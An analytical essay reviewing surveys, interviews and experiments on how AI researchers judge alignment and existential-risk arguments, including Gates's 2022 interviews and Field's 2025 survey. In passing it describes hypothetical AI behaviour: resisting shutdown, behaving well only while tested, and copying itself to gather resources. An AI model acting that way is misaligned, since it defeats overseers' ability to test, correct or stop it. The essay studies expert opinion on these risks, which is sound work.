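In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers over Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 at random from authors at two leading machine-learning conferences and found the other five through recommendations.

Gates introduced the alignment problem with an imaginary AI chief executive. Its owner tells it to maximise profit while trying not to exploit people, run out of money or cause side effects, but nobody knows how to turn these wishes into mathematics that a machine can optimise. Gates then asked what the researcher thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems "will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended", and that this is dangerous (Gates, 2022, *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*).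 Gates also asked about instrumental convergence, specifically whether such systems would have a dangerous incentive to avoid being switched off.

The researchers were given the serious argument. In a talk about the project, Gates (2022) told computer scientists that the story was about an AI indifferent to people, much as people are indifferent to the ants they step on, rather than a malicious one like the Terminator.

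About 76% of the 97 researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. At some point in the interview, 55 of them called the alignment argument valid, including 30 who had not heard of alignment before. Those 30 were roughly 53% of the 57 or so newcomers, compared with about 63% of the others who called it valid. With so few people, that gap could easily be due to chance.

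These newcomers had presumably seen the same films as everyone else. If knowing only the caricature kept practitioners from taking the careful version seriously, far fewer than half should have accepted it. Unfamiliarity fits the result much better, because many researchers who didn't know the argument found it reasonable once somebody explained it.

The interviews are a weaker test of how rebutting caricatures affects experts. The median interviewee was about 30 years old, and 38 of the 97 were PhD students, so few can have spent years answering reporters. The more established researchers in the sample were, if anything, more receptive. Those who rejected the arguments had published less influential work on average, and researchers at higher-ranked universities tended to be more accepting (a correlation of 0.37). Like the answers of highly cited researchers in the 2023 survey, this counts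 slightly against the idea that rebutting caricatures leads experts to discount serious arguments, though Gates tested many such relationships without correcting for the number of tests.

"Valid at some point" is also a generous standard. Fifty-eight researchers called the argument invalid at some point, so at least 18 said both. Some may have accepted that objectives will be flawed but denied that this is dangerous, and others may have changed their minds as they talked.

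### What the objections were aimed at

The website lists the common reasons for rejecting the alignment argument. Each one denies something the argument needs.

| Objection | What it denies |
|---|---|
| Ordinary AI development will solve alignment problems | That people will fail to fix the flaw in time |
| People will test systems before releasing them | That people will fail to notice the flaw in time |
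| Designers will not write an objective that causes the problem | That the objective will be flawed |
| Humans have alignment problems too | That a misaligned machine is much worse than a misaligned person |
| Alignment doesn't have to be perfect | That a small flaw does great harm |

None of these depends on whether machines can be conscious or hate anyone. Researchers most often objected to instrumental convergence by saying that designers would choose a better objective, or that people or other AI systems would supervise the machine. LeCun had made nearly the same points to Russell in 2019.

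The objections vary in strength. The comparison with humans works well for a machine about as capable as one person, since a dishonest executive can do only so much before colleagues intervene. It works less well for a machine that can copy itself and buy more computing power, which Gates assumed in his talk. Testing is a good answer if a machine behaves the same way during and after a test, but a machine that understood the test would have a reason to behave well until it was over. The point about perfection has some force, because Russell claimed only that unlisted variables will "often" go to extremes.

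Most of this looks like reasoned disagreement by the test used for LeCun. But Gates had just laid out the argument for the researchers, so they had little reason to rebut a caricature. The same people might have started with Skynet if a reporter had asked them about dangerous AI. The categories also come from summaries of what people said, and a summary such as "testing will catch it" can make a dismissive remark sound more considered than it was.

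Gates also found that expecting AI able to do all human jobs was close to a prerequisite for worrying about it. About a fifth of the researchers, interviewed before ChatGPT's release, thought such AI would never arrive, most often because they could not see current progress leading to it. Yet nine of the 30 people who said "never" at some point also gave a date during the same conversation. The analysts checked four of these cases, and in all four "never" came first. People with a settled contempt for the subject would be unlikely to change their view of it within an hour.

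### Lasting effects and a friendly interviewer

Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of those, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new in their work. People who had reported changing their minds during the interview were much more likely to report a lasting effect.

If carry-over were strong and common, an hour's conversation should have had little effect. But the question in the email was only whether there had been an effect, not what it was. A researcher who came away more convinced that alignment is a confused idea could truthfully have answered yes. Gates could not use researchers' sympathy for the arguments to predict who would report an effect, so it would be a mistake to read the 51% as the share who became more worried.

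Politeness may also have raised the figure. Gates paid the participants, plainly thought the risk was real, and sent the follow-up email personally. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) compares the interviews to therapy, in that openness depends on the relationship between the two people as well as on the arguments. Gates thought it had helped to be friendly, know the technical material and have a Stanford position.

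If that is right, the interviews show how researchers respond to the argument under favourable conditions. Someone who would listen patiently to a friendly colleague might still skip a paper with "existential risk" in the title, and carry-over could have most of its harmful effect earlier, when researchers decide what to read.

Gates also didn't ask everyone the same questions. Of the 58 people with a recorded answer on whether they had changed their minds, 24 (41%) said yes, but Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds. If nobody else among the 97 interviewees had done so, the share would be 25%. Gates also tended not to put the question about working on alignment to people who had rejected the arguments. This selection affects the main result much less, since 95 of the 97 gave some response to the alignment argument.

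The counts also depend on judgment, since a remark like "that's true, but we'd notice" could reasonably count as either accepting or rejecting the argument. One assistant sorted most of the answers into categories, and Gates made some corrections but did not systematically check the results. Both could see what the researcher had said elsewhere in the interview.

### Unfamiliarity and low concern

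*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) directly measured how familiar experts were with AI safety. Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly authors at a machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated how well they knew several AI safety ideas and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI, which Field drew from the objections in 42 of Gates's interviews.

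People who knew less about instrumental convergence were more likely to agree that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. With 111 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.05 to −0.40. Field concludes that some skepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting its premises.

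The abstract of his paper has encouraged readers to overestimate how unfamiliar these experts were with instrumental convergence. It states that only 21% had heard of the concept, but the results section gives 21% as the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, which leaves 16% who knew a little. So at least 37% had heard of it, plus however many of the 63% recognised the name.

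Respondents could also know the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term. In the survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to that idea. At least 14% of respondents must have agreed with this while knowing the term barely or not at all.

The correlation has several possible explanations. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it than people who think the worry is silly. About 9% of the respondents were AI safety researchers, who know the vocabulary from their work. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 1.57 for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

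That small group could account for most of the link. Suppose that safety researchers scored two points higher than everyone else on familiarity, and that the standard deviation of familiarity was 1.3 (both numbers are invented). The gap between the groups would then produce a correlation of about −0.19, even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents. Field could check this by leaving the safety researchers out.

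The statement about overstated risks is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify who overstates them. Among all respondents, 43% agreed with it, but 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 20% agreed with both. Those people may have been thinking of newspapers when they responded to the first statement and of their own field when they responded to the second.

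Field suggests that experts may be unfamiliar with the technical literature because public discussion often presents "cartoonish versions" of the concern, such as the Terminator. His survey can't confirm this because he didn't ask anyone how often they had seen such versions or rebutted them. Even if he is right, films might only have drawn attention away from the research, and rebutting them might have done no harm.

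Respondents' written answers differed when they were asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One described the belief that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Another named the belief that we can switch AI off if it behaves badly, and a third thought the biggest danger was that people rule catastrophe out. Field published only a selection of the answers, so readers can't tell which was typical.

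### Four readings

Field then gave each participant one of four short texts at random and asked again for their views on the same nine statements. One text was an excerpt from Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, the essay AI Impacts had used in its 2016 survey. Another came from Bill Joy's essay on self-copying technologies, and a third from *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, used as the comparison, was a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI that didn't mention extinction.

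Answers moved slightly towards more concern, but the change was not statistically significant. The four texts did not differ reliably in their effects, though readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing.

The experts read a careful argument and kept their opinions, but this is weak support for carry-over. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, the study would reliably detect a difference between two texts only if it were large, about 0.85 standard deviations in how far people's answers moved. The readings also took less than five minutes, and many participants already agreed that researchers should be concerned, so their answers to that question had little room to move.

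The result is also hard to reconcile with the unfamiliarity explanation. If many experts doubt the risk because they have never encountered the argument, Russell's excerpt should have shifted their views. It might have shifted only the views of those who didn't know the argument, but Field doesn't report the shifts separately for these groups.

Some complaints about the readings engage closely with the text. One participant objected to extrapolating from a trend, observing that by the same reasoning transistors would eventually become smaller than physics allows. Another complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". The word "usual" treats the text as one more example of a familiar kind, as one would expect from carry-over. But the complaint also fairly describes some writing about AI, and Field doesn't identify which text the participant had read.

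### The texts researchers preferred

If researchers discount arguments that resemble the caricature, they should prefer versions that resemble it less. Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, asked 28 researchers who had written machine-learning papers to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. The participants rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

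The participants preferred technical pieces by machine-learning researchers. They gave the highest ratings to blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, on how larger AI systems develop unexpected abilities. Gates's talk about the interviews came second, and Russell's essay ranked in the middle. They gave the lowest ratings to the two pieces that dealt most directly with catastrophe, an essay by Ajeya Cotra and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI. In their comments, participants said they disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear, and asked for evidence instead of speculation.

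A narrow form of carry-over predicts roughly this pattern, with the most resistance to the texts that most resemble a film about a machine takeover. But the texts also differed in many other ways. In the discussion of the study on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI risk, several readers pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment or existential risk, so people can agree with them without accepting anything alarming. Another reader suspected that the authors' standing had driven the ratings, since people may call an idea deep when they respect its author and "speculative" when they don't, and proposed repeating the study with the names switched.

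Another critic thought the study assumed the arguments were correct and treated the researchers' dislike of them as a problem of presentation. Researchers may have rated Carlsmith's talk low because they found the argument weak. Asking for evidence is a reasonable response to a claim about machines that did not exist in 2022, though it could also reflect scientists' general preference for undramatic conclusions.

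All participants got the readings in the same order, but fatigue can't explain the low scores, because Gates's talk and another well-liked piece came last. The small differences near the top mean little. For example, Steinhardt's average liking score of 5.7 and Gates's 5.4 are well within the range of chance. The ratings also don't measure persuasion, since nobody asked participants whether a text had changed their minds about the risk.

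A better experiment would vary only the framing of a single author's argument. Half the participants would read Russell's argument as a technical problem about objectives, and the other half would read it after a paragraph about killer robots. If participants who often respond to the public marked down the second version more than their colleagues did, that would be the most direct evidence for carry-over so far.

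### Two months of argument

A few minutes of reading may be too little to change a considered opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a longer exercise, described in its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024). Over about two months in April and May 2023, 22 people who disagreed sharply about the danger from AI read each other's arguments and looked for questions whose answers would bring them closer together.

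The concerned side put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical side put it at 0.12%. Neither side moved far towards the other. One of the best questions they found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

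The sceptics were mostly generalist forecasters with good records of predicting world events, and the AI experts were the worried ones, although people sometimes cite this as a case of experts refusing to listen. Few of the sceptics had built AI systems or had to defend the field against film plots, so carry-over from rebutting caricatures can hardly explain why they held firm. They heard the argument for weeks and still put the risk near a tenth of a percent, so an AI researcher who does the same has not necessarily been influenced by rebutting caricatures.

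80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) points out that some of the sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe from AI within the next thousand years. Over that period, the sceptics' median forecast for a broader set of severe harms was 30%, not far from the concerned group's 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would transform the world and how well people would adapt.

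*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, breaks down arguments about AI risk from Lex Fridman's podcast into their premises and also finds a disagreement about how the world works. The dispute over extinction was largely about whether designers determine how a complex system behaves, or whether it can develop behaviour that nobody designed. This resembles a division in Field's survey, where people who saw future AI as a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always turn AI off. Podcast guests are practised speakers, so they may make their disagreement sound more orderly than it is.

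### Newer evidence

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) offers the best recent comparison between newcomers and people who know the argument. It surveyed an audience at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similar loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

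| Familiarity with the argument beforehand | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

All the groups started with similar estimates, so lower initial worry does not explain why the newcomers changed their estimates more. The larger change would be expected if hearing the argument for the first time matters most, since people who already knew it had less to learn from the lecture.

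The bottom row is weak evidence of resistance among experts because it contains only ten people, two of whom lowered their estimates. If the two who moved were each equally likely to go up or down, both would go down a quarter of the time. "Expert" here means someone who considered themselves an expert on the arguments for existential risk, whether or not they built AI. Most of the audience worked outside universities, and their median estimate was around 50% before Soares spoke, ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. Soares also co-wrote the study of his own lecture. The study provides some evidence about unfamiliarity in general, but very little about practitioners.

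In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. All but two of the researchers were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion, the idea that the AAAI panel had associated with futurists and science-fiction authors in 2009.

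One researcher at an AI company took the idea of a "singularity" seriously and defended the word "though it is mocked", because they could not picture what would follow once a system was improving itself so quickly.

The sample can't show how common that attitude is. The team invited 182 people, and many of those who accepted had published on self-improving AI, attended workshops on related subjects or been recommended by earlier participants. These people had more reason than most to think the subject worthwhile.

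Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers may have been less sceptical because they saw stronger systems earlier, or because people who expect rapid progress choose to work there. Self-interest doesn't easily explain the difference, because company researchers would seem to have more reason to play down a danger in their own work, although a belief in explosive growth can also attract investors. The team didn't ask the researchers in either group how often they had answered questions about killer robots.
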